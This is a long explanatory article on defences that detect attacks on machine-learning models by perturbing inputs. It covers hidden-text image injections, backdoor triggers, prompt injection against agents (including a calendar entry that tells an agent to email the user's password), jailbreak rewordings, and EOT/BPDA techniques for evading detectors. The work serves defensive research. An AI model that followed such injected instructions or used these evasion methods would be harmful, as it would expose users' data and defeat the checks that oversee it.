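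Suppose the hidden text consists of black pixels (0) on a light background (0.8), and its letters cover 10% of the picture. Within the letters, the restored copy is entirely black, so 15 of every 16 pixels differ from the original by 0.8. The average squared difference over the whole picture is 0.1 × (15/16) × 0.64, or 0.06. If the pixels of an ordinary photograph change by about 0.02, its average squared difference is 0.0004, so a threshold between the two is easy to choose.

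Real attacks can be subtler. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits mainly altered dark areas of the picture, where changes are harder to see. Smaller changes also give a lower score. Some ordinary images score high, since fine print, fabric and screenshots full of thin lines lose detail when they are shrunk. The detector also has to copy the product's scaling method and final size, because a different method might read different pixels and not reveal the hidden text.

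This test compares pixels, so it doesn't have to run the model. A detector that compares the model's responses could work too, but only if it transforms the picture before the product shrinks it. In the example above, moving the full-size picture by one pixel would make the scaler pick different pixels and lose the text. After shrinking, the instruction is ordinary readable text, and the model would probably still follow it after slight blurring or compression.

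Developers can also avoid the problem without a detector. According to CyberInsider, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. The confirmation step would also protect against instructions that are readable at any image size, which comparing two sizes cannot detect.

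## When unusual stability is the warning sign

The detectors described so far flag an input when the model's output changes too much. With some attacks, the output stays the same even when the input has changed so much that the output should change too. To catch these attacks, a defender alters the input more heavily, often enough to change its meaning, and flags the original if the instability score is too low.

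### Backdoors that survive heavy changes

An attacker who trains or supplies a model can plant a backdoor in it. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to some training images and labels them all as one chosen class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. In a face recognition system, the trigger could be a pair of black-rimmed glasses that makes any wearer pass for someone with privileged access.

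*STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) exploits the fact that such a trigger works on any image. It blends the incoming picture with other pictures drawn at random. A cat blended with a truck should get a low-confidence prediction, but if the cat picture carries a trigger for "horse", the classifier still predicts "horse" with high confidence.

STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy. For class probabilities pᵢ, the entropy of one blended copy is

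H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when the classifier is certain and 3.32 when ten classes are equally likely. The score is the average over all copies.

Suppose the model gives one blended copy of a clean cat picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another copy 0.7 and 0.3. Their entropies are 1.36 and 0.88, so the score, which is the average, is 1.12. When the same picture contains the trigger, the copies get 0.99 and 0.01, then 0.999 and 0.001, and the score is 0.05. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.28 for one trigger on CIFAR-10, which would separate the two pictures.

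The STRIP paper describes the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy. If the classifier confidently gave every copy a different label, the score would be close to 0 and STRIP would flag the picture.

With thresholds set for 1% false positives, STRIP detected every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. On MNIST, it detected all images with one trigger and 98% with another. Ten blended copies were enough for the traffic signs, where the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 an ordinary prediction takes.

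Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP does not reliably detect triggers that work only on certain classes. These triggers also depend on the rest of the picture, so blending can disrupt them.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the brightness instead. It makes five copies of the image, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at white. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original image's predicted label, so four out of five gives 0.8. A high score suggests a backdoor. The method needs only the predicted labels. Some classes are naturally more stable than others, so a second version adjusts the score using 100 clean images per class. The table gives this version's AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

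| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| An adversarial pattern across the image | 0.671 | 0.830 |
| A slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| A different faint pattern for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP did no better than chance on the last two. Blending probably damages a trigger spread across the whole picture more than it damages a solid patch. However, Guo and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier detectors more generally to their assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is the same in every image.

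### A test word for text classifiers

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains why backdoors are so stable. During training, the trigger has to produce the attacker's label even in texts whose content supports the opposite label. This resembles adversarial training, but with whole texts in place of small perturbations. One of the paper's models assigned the attacker's label to more than 99% of random-word strings containing the trigger.

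The detector protects one label at a time, such as "positive" for reviews. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding until adding the word to a clean positive review lowers the probability of "positive" by a moderate amount, for example at least 0.1. The detector then adds this word to each incoming text that the model labels positive. A drop from 0.97 to 0.80 is normal, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.985 suggests that the text contains a trigger that keeps the probability high.

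At a false positive rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in nine tests on reviews, while STRIP, adapted to text, missed between 1% and 48%. STRIP replaces some of the words, and when it replaces the trigger, the altered copy behaves like a clean text. RAP only adds a word, so the trigger stays in place. In five of six tests on offensive language, RAP missed less than 0.2% of triggered texts, and in the other it missed 9.7%.

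The defender needs access to the model's embeddings to build the test word. Yang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the model more stable on clean texts during training, which would narrow the gap RAP measures.

### Agents that act without the user's request

An agent that behaves the same way after its task changes can also be a sign of prompt injection. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs an AI agent twice at each step. The original run has the user's task and everything the agent has retrieved so far. The masked run replaces the user's task with a neutral one that asks the agent to summarise the retrieved material and carry out any instructions in it. MELON then compares the tool calls (actions such as sending an email or making a payment) from the two runs.

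Suppose a user asks for a summary of tomorrow's meetings, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The masked run hides the user's request from the agent, so any email the agent tries to send must come from the calendar. If it tries to send the same email in the original run, it is probably following the hidden instruction there too. Without an injection, the masked run should produce only a summary, so there is no email for the original run to match.

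MELON turns each tool call into a short description and flags the original run if the cosine similarity between one of its descriptions and one from the masked run exceeds 0.8. It keeps all earlier calls from the masked run, because the original run may finish part of the user's task before starting the injected one. MELON compares only tool calls. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the agent's text, the success rate of one attack rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the two runs often worded their replies differently while taking the same action.

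On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases, MELON reduced the average success rate of four static attacks against a GPT-4o agent from 16.1% to 0.24%. Attacks designed to defeat MELON have since succeeded much more often. MELON also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 80% to 68%, and its second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

The false positive rate was 9.3%, or nine of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. The agent was doing what its user wanted, though Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks. Comparing the two runs cannot show whether the user trusts the source.

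Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, nearly three quarters achieved their aim through text alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare.

MELON's claim to be "provable" rests on a version that averages the similarity over n different neutral tasks. If an attack's expected similarity is μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of missing it is at most

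exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. It holds only if results for different tasks are independent and μ is above θ. An attacker can break the guarantee by pushing μ below θ with an injection that acts only when the user's real task is present.

### Which part of the input the result depends on

These cases suggest a general rule. An attack makes the model's result depend on the wrong part of the input, such as a trigger or an injected instruction. If the detector damages that part, the result changes unusually much. If it leaves that part intact and changes the rest, the result changes unusually little. The same kind of attack can therefore give either signal:

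| Attack | Detector | What the detector alters | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | UniGuardian | Random words, sometimes including the trigger | A large change |
| Trigger word | RAP | The text around the trigger | A small change |
| Prompt injection | JailGuard | The whole prompt, including the injection | A large change |
| Prompt injection | MELON | Only the user's task | A small change |

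The rule also explains STRIP's trouble with text. STRIP flags stability, but its changes to the text sometimes replace the trigger, which produces the instability that UniGuardian flags. A defender who doesn't know where the attack is can't be sure which signal a random change will produce.

### False stability in CLIP

Attacks on CLIP fit the rule badly. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, add random noise n to an image x and measure how far its embedding f(x) moves, relative to the embedding's length:

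τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

When the noise changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". As they made the noise stronger, τ rose disproportionately for the attacked images.

The defence adds noise of up to 4/255 and checks whether τ is below 0.2. If so, it treats the image as a probable attack and counterattacks, using a few gradient steps to alter the image so that its embedding moves as far as possible from its starting point. CLIP then classifies the altered image. The defence doesn't need to know the correct label.

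Across 16 datasets, PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%. The defence restored it to 39.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 59.8%. With a budget of 4/255, it restored accuracy on attacked images to only 20.6%. In later tests in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the defended model's accuracy on attacked images also fell as the budget grew, from 52% at 1/255 to 4% at 16/255.

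Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Beyond False Stability* that strong noise separates attacked images from clean ones much more clearly than weak noise does. Attacked images were only slightly more stable than clean ones under weak noise, but far less stable under strong noise. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise and with changes to colour and geometry.

They kept the counterattack but replaced the check that triggers it. The new check adds noise of up to 24/255 and flags images whose embeddings move too far. On eight datasets, accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, close to undefended CLIP's 76.1%. Accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%. As in Xing and colleagues' work, the attacks in these tests were not adapted to the defence.

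Both checks add noise to the whole image and differ only in its strength, so the rule about which part the detector alters cannot explain why the signal reverses. Extending the rule to say that strong noise destroys the attacker's pattern while weak noise leaves it intact would explain the instability under strong noise, but not why attacked images are more stable than clean ones under weak noise.

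To explain this stability, Xing and colleagues argue that PGD moves an image along the directions to which CLIP is most sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But random noise has only a tiny component in any given direction, whether the image is attacked or clean, so the argument is incomplete. Malik and colleagues suggest that the attack moves the embedding into a small, isolated region, and that only strong noise pushes it out. As evidence, they found no meaningful gap in stability between attacked and clean images in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which should have fewer such regions.

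Whether an attacked image looks stable also depends on what is measured. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips and rotates an image and compares the directions in which its embedding moves. The directions are similar for attacked images and scattered for clean ones. An attacked image's embedding can therefore move far, which looks unstable, but in a consistent direction.

ATAC uses the average direction to correct the embedding, and its results look too good. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it classified 66% of attacked images correctly but only 16% of clean ones. CLIP cannot have learned more about the attacked photographs than the clean ones, so the extra information must come from the attack. The attacker used the correct label to decide which way to push each image, and the correction can recover that label. Su and Balogh acknowledge that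 ATAC exploits this flaw, but report that it still outperforms other defences against attacks that limit or remove the flaw.

### Thresholds on both sides

If attacks can be either too stable or too unstable, a detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, with some loss of sensitivity to each kind of attack. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution and an attack raises them by an average of two standard deviations without changing their spread. At a 5% false positive rate, a single upper threshold catches 64% of these attacks. Splitting the 5% evenly between an upper and a lower threshold reduces this to 52%, but the detector then also catches 52% of attacks that lower scores by the same amount, almost all of which the single threshold misses.

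This is a reasonable trade for a defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, though it doesn't help when an attack's scores fall in the ordinary range. For CLIP, at some noise strength between weak and strong, attacked and clean embeddings move equally far on average. Two thresholds at that strength might detect very little, but measuring under both weak and strong noise could reveal the reversal.

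Combining different transformations can also make evasion harder. Guo and colleagues built an adaptive attack on SCALE-UP by training the backdoored model to label triggered images correctly after brightening. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.467, but it also made the trigger fail under small amounts of random noise that hardly affected the original backdoor. A defender who checked for both stability under brightening and instability under noise could catch either the original backdoor or the adapted one. However, an attacker could then train against both checks. Yu and colleagues' pair of checks for ordinary adversarial examples failed against an attack that found images between the two extremes.

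Backdoor attackers have a further advantage because they can also change how the model responds to clean inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor on blended images with random labels, which gave clean and triggered images similar entropies. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. However, the entropies were all above 3.0, whereas clean images had previously averaged about 1.1. A defender who knew the normal range would therefore notice that something was wrong with the model, but couldn't tell which inputs carried the trigger.

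*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out the same giveaway and trains the backdoor to match the two sets of entropies instead. They became nearly identical, so a threshold on either side could detect almost nothing. This training lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.4% and the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 95.2%.

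## Ordinary inputs that are unstable, and the cost of false alarms

An instability detector can work only if ordinary inputs are stable, which is the second premise of the argument. Most ordinary inputs are stable, but attacks are rare, so even a small minority of unstable ordinary inputs can trigger far more alarms than the attacks do.

### Harmless changes that alter the answer

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions in ways that should not affect the answer. The table shows how much accuracy four of their eight models lost on six multiple-choice tests under the most harmful change of each type. "Padding" means adding characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

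| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be steadier in normal use. Layout can matter more than typos. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) finds that changing only the separator between a prompt's worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

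Paraphrasing did little harm to most models here, but synonyms and translation caused the most false alarms in JailGuard's tests. The quality of the rewording probably explains part of the difference. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and they suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

Models' answers to questions about images are no more stable. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked a model whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left changed the answer from yes to no. On 560 images, sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, and 19% of the images got a different answer at least once. If the changes had been spread randomly across the images, eight shifts per image would have changed the answer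 at least once for about half of them, so a minority of images must be very unstable.

Pictures of text were less stable in some tests. Rotating the image by 30 degrees in either direction changed one Qwen model's answer at least once for 26% of document images, compared with 14% of general photographs.

Accuracy figures understate this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), shifting the images given to a small Qwen model made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. The model's internal activity could also change a lot while its answer stayed the same. Laying a line of text over the picture left four in five answers unchanged, but it reduced the average cosine similarity of one internal representation to 0.87, compared with about 0.99 for small shifts. A detector that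 scores internal activity could therefore raise an alarm when the user would have noticed nothing. Larger models were no more stable.

### Refusals near the boundary

Models are also inconsistent about requests close to the limit of what they allow. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) collected about 65 requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, such as requests for ransomware notes or malware, and tried 25 rewordings of each. The models still refused about 95% of the time, but 32% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 28% of those to GPT-4o got at least a partial answer at least once.

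If every rewording had been equally likely to succeed, about 74% of the GPT-4.1 requests would have succeeded at least once. A few fragile requests must account for most of the failures. For GPT-4.1, 24% of the rewordings succeeded when the request was for ransomware text, and none did when it was for executable malware. Some rewordings asked for less detail or a more abstract answer, so a different response was not always a mistake.

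Those requests were harmful, so flagging them would do little damage. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, grouped into sets of paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini refused 3.8% of them, o3 refused 8.2% and the two Llama 2 models refused about 60%, and the models often accepted a close paraphrase of a prompt they had refused. If a model refuses 5% of the altered copies of a harmless question, it will refuse at least one of JailGuard's eight copies 34% of the time, and one refusal can be enough to raise an alarm.

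### Variation without any transformation

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 unchanged harmful prompts five times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At a temperature of 1, the responses to between 13% and 24% of the prompts varied between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

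At a temperature of 0, a model always takes the most likely token, yet 5–12% of the prompts still changed category. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the model that judged the responses. For one of the four models, the judge alone caused at least 9 of 81 changes.

Answers to open-ended tasks vary more by design. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variation in how much models produced to rerunning them and 4% to the prompt. For originality, rerunning accounted for 11% and the prompt for 36%. *JailGuard* reports that its detector wrongly flags prompts such as a request to suggest names for a friendly Telegram group, because the model gives different names every time.

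### How to measure the two separately

A defender can separate the two kinds of variation by running the original prompt several times, as well as its altered copies. Suppose a score of 0 means that two responses have the same meaning and 1 means that they have nothing in common:

| Prompt | Between runs of the original | Between original and altered copies | Added by the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
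| Request for group names | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak that needs an exact string | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak that works by luck | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

All three look alike in the middle column. Subtracting the first column clears the request for names, but it also clears the lucky jailbreak. A defender who subtracts re-run variation therefore loses one of the signals the test could have used.

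Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a formal test:

1. Generate k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Compute the similarities among the original's responses, and the similarities between the two sets.
3. Measure how far apart these two distributions of similarities are, and call the result T.
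4. Shuffle all 2k responses into two random groups, recompute T, and repeat this B times.

If c of the shuffles give a value at least as large as T, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). A small p-value means re-running alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The number of responses limits how strict the test can be. Six responses split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so with k = 3 the test cannot reliably support a p-value below 5%. A p-value threshold of 0.1% requires at least seven responses per version, or 14 in total. The test also detects only whether the transformation had an effect, so a harmless prompt whose answer depends on its wording will keep failing it.

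Developers can make an estimate with less computation by testing a sample of prompts in advance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the standard deviation of answers over ten runs of one wording with the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature 0. Larsen's results suggest that the standard deviation over 30 wordings still includes a little variation between runs.

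Studies that run each wording once cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues find that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are correct, but they describe this as an upper bound. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time however it is worded, their method still attributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the wording.

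### Who gets the false alarms

Some people regularly send unstable inputs, so false alarms probably fall repeatedly on them. Programmers are one such group, because changing one character can break a line of code. People asking about a quotation, a password rule or an error message have a similar problem, since a synonym changes what they asked about. Translating a prompt into another language and back does the most damage when the user writes in a language the translator handles badly. In all these cases, the responses differ because the altered copies no longer ask the same question.

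*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) finds that false refusals varied with the wording of the prompt when models judged whether text was offensive, but hardly varied in a test of logical inference. People who work with sensitive material, such as content moderators, would therefore get more inconsistent refusals than people who use models for logical reasoning.

An overall false positive rate does not show such differences. A detector that flags 1% of benign inputs from 90% of users and 41% of benign inputs from the other 10% could have an overall rate of 5%. A defender could avoid some of these errors by leaving code blocks and quoted strings unchanged, but an attacker could then hide an attack inside them.

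### What a flag is worth

Let a be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The number of false alarms for each attack caught is

f × (1 − a) / (d × a)

With one attack per 10,000 inputs, 85% detection and 5% false positives, this comes to about 590. Only 0.17% of flags point to a real attack. Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would only reduce the number of false alarms per attack to 500. The false positive rate has to fall instead:

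| Share of flags that are attacks | False positive rate required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.077% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.0085% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.00094% |

Published rates are far from this. Feature squeezing flagged 4–8% of ordinary images, and JailGuard flagged about 14% of ordinary text prompts. Attacks made up 40% of the prompts in JailGuard's test data, a ratio chosen "to simulate the data distribution in the real world". On that data, about four in five of its flags were correct. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each attack it caught.

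Products differ in how often people attack them, and the number of false alarms per attack caught falls roughly in proportion as attacks become more common. At one attack per 100 inputs, the detector with a 5% false positive rate would raise only about six false alarms for each attack it caught.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0085%, a developer would need to test about 35,000 ordinary inputs and get no false alarms. Getting none on JailGuard's 6,000 ordinary text prompts would show only that the rate was below about 0.05%.

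### The price of running the model again

JailGuard's eight copies used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and JailGuard detects 86% of attacks, each attack caught costs about $116. At any price, eight altered copies require about eight times as much computation as the answer the user asked for. Checking an agent that reads new material at each of 50 steps would take 400 extra runs.

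A defender can run the copies at the same time, which takes one to two seconds in total but needs more memory. For the image model MiniGPT-4, eight copies added 3.95 GB to the 15.68 GB the model already used. The user also has to wait if the product withholds its answer until the copies finish.

### Second checks and milder responses

A two-stage detector saves computation by running a longer test only on inputs that a shorter one flags, as VALD does for images. Suppose the first stage needs one extra run, catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of ordinary inputs. The second needs eight runs and confirms 90% of the attacks and 2% of the ordinary inputs that reach it. Together they catch 85.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about 12 false alarms per attack caught. The detector averages 1.4 extra runs per input, compared with eight if every input went straight to the second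 stage.

This calculation assumes that the second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms. If both stages test for instability, naturally unstable inputs may fail both. If the second stage wrongly confirmed half of those inputs, about 290 false alarms would remain for each attack caught.

It therefore helps if the second stage looks at different evidence, such as the response. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, on harmless prompts that look toxic. It flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also read the response.

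The defender also chooses what happens after a flag. Suppose a successful attack does $1,000 of damage. With 590 false alarms per attack caught, acting on flags is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $1.70 per flag. A second check that costs one cent is well under that limit, but five minutes of a human reviewer's time probably is not. Refusing the request costs the defender nothing directly, but hundreds of ordinary users go without answers for each attack stopped. A milder option is to answer as usual and ask the user to confirm before an agent sends an email or makes a payment.

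### Independent comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared 13 guardrail set-ups on the model Llama 3 8B, using nine kinds of jailbreak. They ranked the set-ups by the average of five equally weighted scores for attack success, attacks that passed the guardrail, delay, memory and false positives. SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff are the two that test for instability. Prompt Guard is a small classifier, and GuardReasoner is a language model that reasons step by step before judging an input.

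| Guardrail | Average attack success | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 1 |
| WildGuard, reading the response | 15.8% | 4 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 5 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, reading the prompt | 13.5% | 13 |

Attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail. Nearly all the increase came from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Its success rate rose from 23% to 89%. Over the other eight attacks, SmoothLLM made almost no difference on average, at 23.0% compared with 23.8%. But it reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes, the attack it was designed to stop, from 13% to 2%.

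Gradient Cuff stopped more attacks, but it added one of the longest delays and flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail in the comparison. Its developers had reported false positive rates of 2.2% and 3.4% on older models.

The ranking depends heavily on the equal weights. GuardReasoner came last despite having the lowest attack success rate, because it was slow and used the most memory. Without memory in the average, WildGuard with access to the response comes first and SmoothLLM comes last.

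Wang and colleagues did not include JailGuard in this ranking. JailGuard's developers recommend tuning its transformations and their probabilities to each system before deployment, because the best settings depend on the model. A company that tuned them would also have to remeasure the false positive rate on its own users' inputs.

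## Attacks optimised to survive transformations

The argument's third premise is that an attacker cannot make an attack stable without much effort. Most adaptive attacks described so far targeted a particular detector. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is more general because it works against any transformation the attacker can simulate.

### Optimising for the average

An ordinary attack searches for an altered image x′ that receives the attacker's chosen label y. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, searched for one that keeps the label under a whole range of transformations t:

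maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

E is the average over randomly drawn transformations, P is the classifier's probability and d measures the visible difference from the original image x. The attacker cannot compute the average exactly, so each step draws n new transformations and follows the mean of their gradients:

(1/n) × Σᵢ ∇ log P(y | tᵢ(x′))

To evade a detector that compares labels, the attacker includes the unaltered image in the average, so that the label is the same before and after the transformation. If the detector compares logits, the attacker can add a term for the logits, as logit matching does.

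In the earlier linear classifier example, the clean image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the noise has standard deviation 0.25. A search that checks only the exact image can stop at an attack of length 1.05, which gets the wrong label, but only 58% of its noisy copies do. Moving 0.1 further raises this to 73%, so an attack that maximises the average over noisy copies continues further past the boundary. By the flip-probability formula, the share reaches 99% at a length of 1.58, where another 0.1 adds less than one percentage point.

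Noise affects only how long this attack has to be. Cropping, rotation and blurring can also change its best direction, because each makes the score depend on the original pixels in a different way. If the best directions for K transformations are all perpendicular, an attack that raises the score equally under all of them has to be √K times as long as an attack on one. That is twice as long for four transformations and five times as long for 25. The extra length is small when the directions nearly coincide, but if two are exactly opposite, no attack can raise the score under both.

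Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations usually required a larger change. The size of the increase varies widely. In the results covered in earlier sections, it was about three times for He and colleagues' attack on feature squeezing and ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across WaveGuard's five audio transformations.

### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

The first tests of EOT used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees with shifts, changes in scale and brightness, and added noise. On average, the classifier gave the altered pictures the target label under 96.4% of new random transformations.

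In 2016, researchers photographed printed adversarial examples with a phone, and some still fooled the classifier when the camera faced the page almost directly. Athalye and colleagues wanted to make objects that fooled a classifier from any side. They treated rendering a 3D model as one more transformation and optimised the model's surface colours over random camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. They tested 200 combinations of object and target class in simulation, and the classifier assigned the target label in 83.4% of views on average.

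They then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier had always recognised unaltered prints correctly.

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

These objects are robust attacks, but a detector might still catch them. If the photographs were independent, two random views of the baseball would both be classified as "espresso" only about 35% of the time. An attack can therefore succeed in most views and still be much less stable than an ordinary object. However, walking around an object changes the picture far more than the slight crop or blur a detector would use.

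The attackers modelled lighting, camera noise and printing errors only crudely, but their attacks still worked. An attacker may therefore not need to know a defender's exact transformation either.

### Gradients through compression and rounding

EOT needs a gradient through the transformation. Blurring and rotation provide one, but rounding does not. As a pixel value rises, the rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression has the same problem because it involves rounding.

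In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how each pixel affects that prediction. BPDA uses the real transformation in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so the substitute can leave the picture unchanged.

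Suppose a defender rounds pixels to 16 levels, and an attacker wants to raise a pixel that starts at 0.52. Rounding turns 0.52 into 0.533, and a slight increase doesn't change the result. BPDA ignores the rounding when it chooses a direction, so it keeps raising the pixel in steps of 0.01. At 0.57 the rounded value jumps to 0.6, which helps the attacker. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

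The same team used these methods against five transformations that other researchers had proposed for purifying ImageNet pictures. EOT defeated cropping and rescaling, while BPDA defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The other two were both random and non-differentiable, so the team combined the methods against them. The strongest of the five had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests, but the new attack reduced it to zero within the smallest perturbation budget that the defence's designers had considered. To evade a detector, the attack would also have had to fool the classifier on the untransformed picture.

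A defender can try to make BPDA fail. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) notes that the simplest form of BPDA assumes the transformed image stays close to the original, and proposes transformations that break this assumption. A detector can use this approach only to a limited extent, because its transformations must also preserve predictions on ordinary inputs.

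### Secret and random transformations

If the defender chooses the transformation at random, the attacker cannot know which one will be applied. One defence from 2018 enlarged each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allowed about 12,500 combinations. Its designers tested an attack on a few of these combinations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation (EOT) to cut the accuracy to zero, changing each pixel value by at most 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws.

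The attacker doesn't have to try every combination, because many have similar effects on the image. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), attackers typically average over 10 to 30 samples per step. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain from using more than ten samples against the random defences it tested. Randomness therefore often multiplies the work of each step by about ten.

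Randomness can also help the attacker, who can resubmit an input until it passes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that random defences can be less secure than fixed ones for this reason. If an input has a 5% chance of passing a random check, an attacker who can submit it 60 times has a 95% chance of getting it through. A fixed check that rejects the input once will reject it every time. Averaging the score over many random copies removes most of this chance variation, but gives the attacker a nearly fixed score to optimise against.

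A defender can keep the transformation secret, which is different from making it random, but attackers can easily guess common choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about file processing and proposes encrypting each file with a secret key before passing it to the model. That wouldn't suit an instability detector, because encryption destroys the meaning the transformation should preserve.

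### Combining many transformations

A defender can also apply several transformations in a random order. Choosing five from a list of 25 gives more than six million possible sequences, even if the strength of each transformation is fixed. The best-known defence of this kind is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, which draws on ten groups of image transformations.

BaRT's designers tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks as substitutes for the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defence and found this attack weak. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier kept 52% accuracy under it. An attack that treated every transformation as if it did nothing lowered accuracy to 36%, and one that used exact gradients wherever they existed lowered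 it to 25%. The original attack was weak partly because the substitute networks could move information only about ten pixels, so they could not imitate a crop of a 224 × 224 picture.

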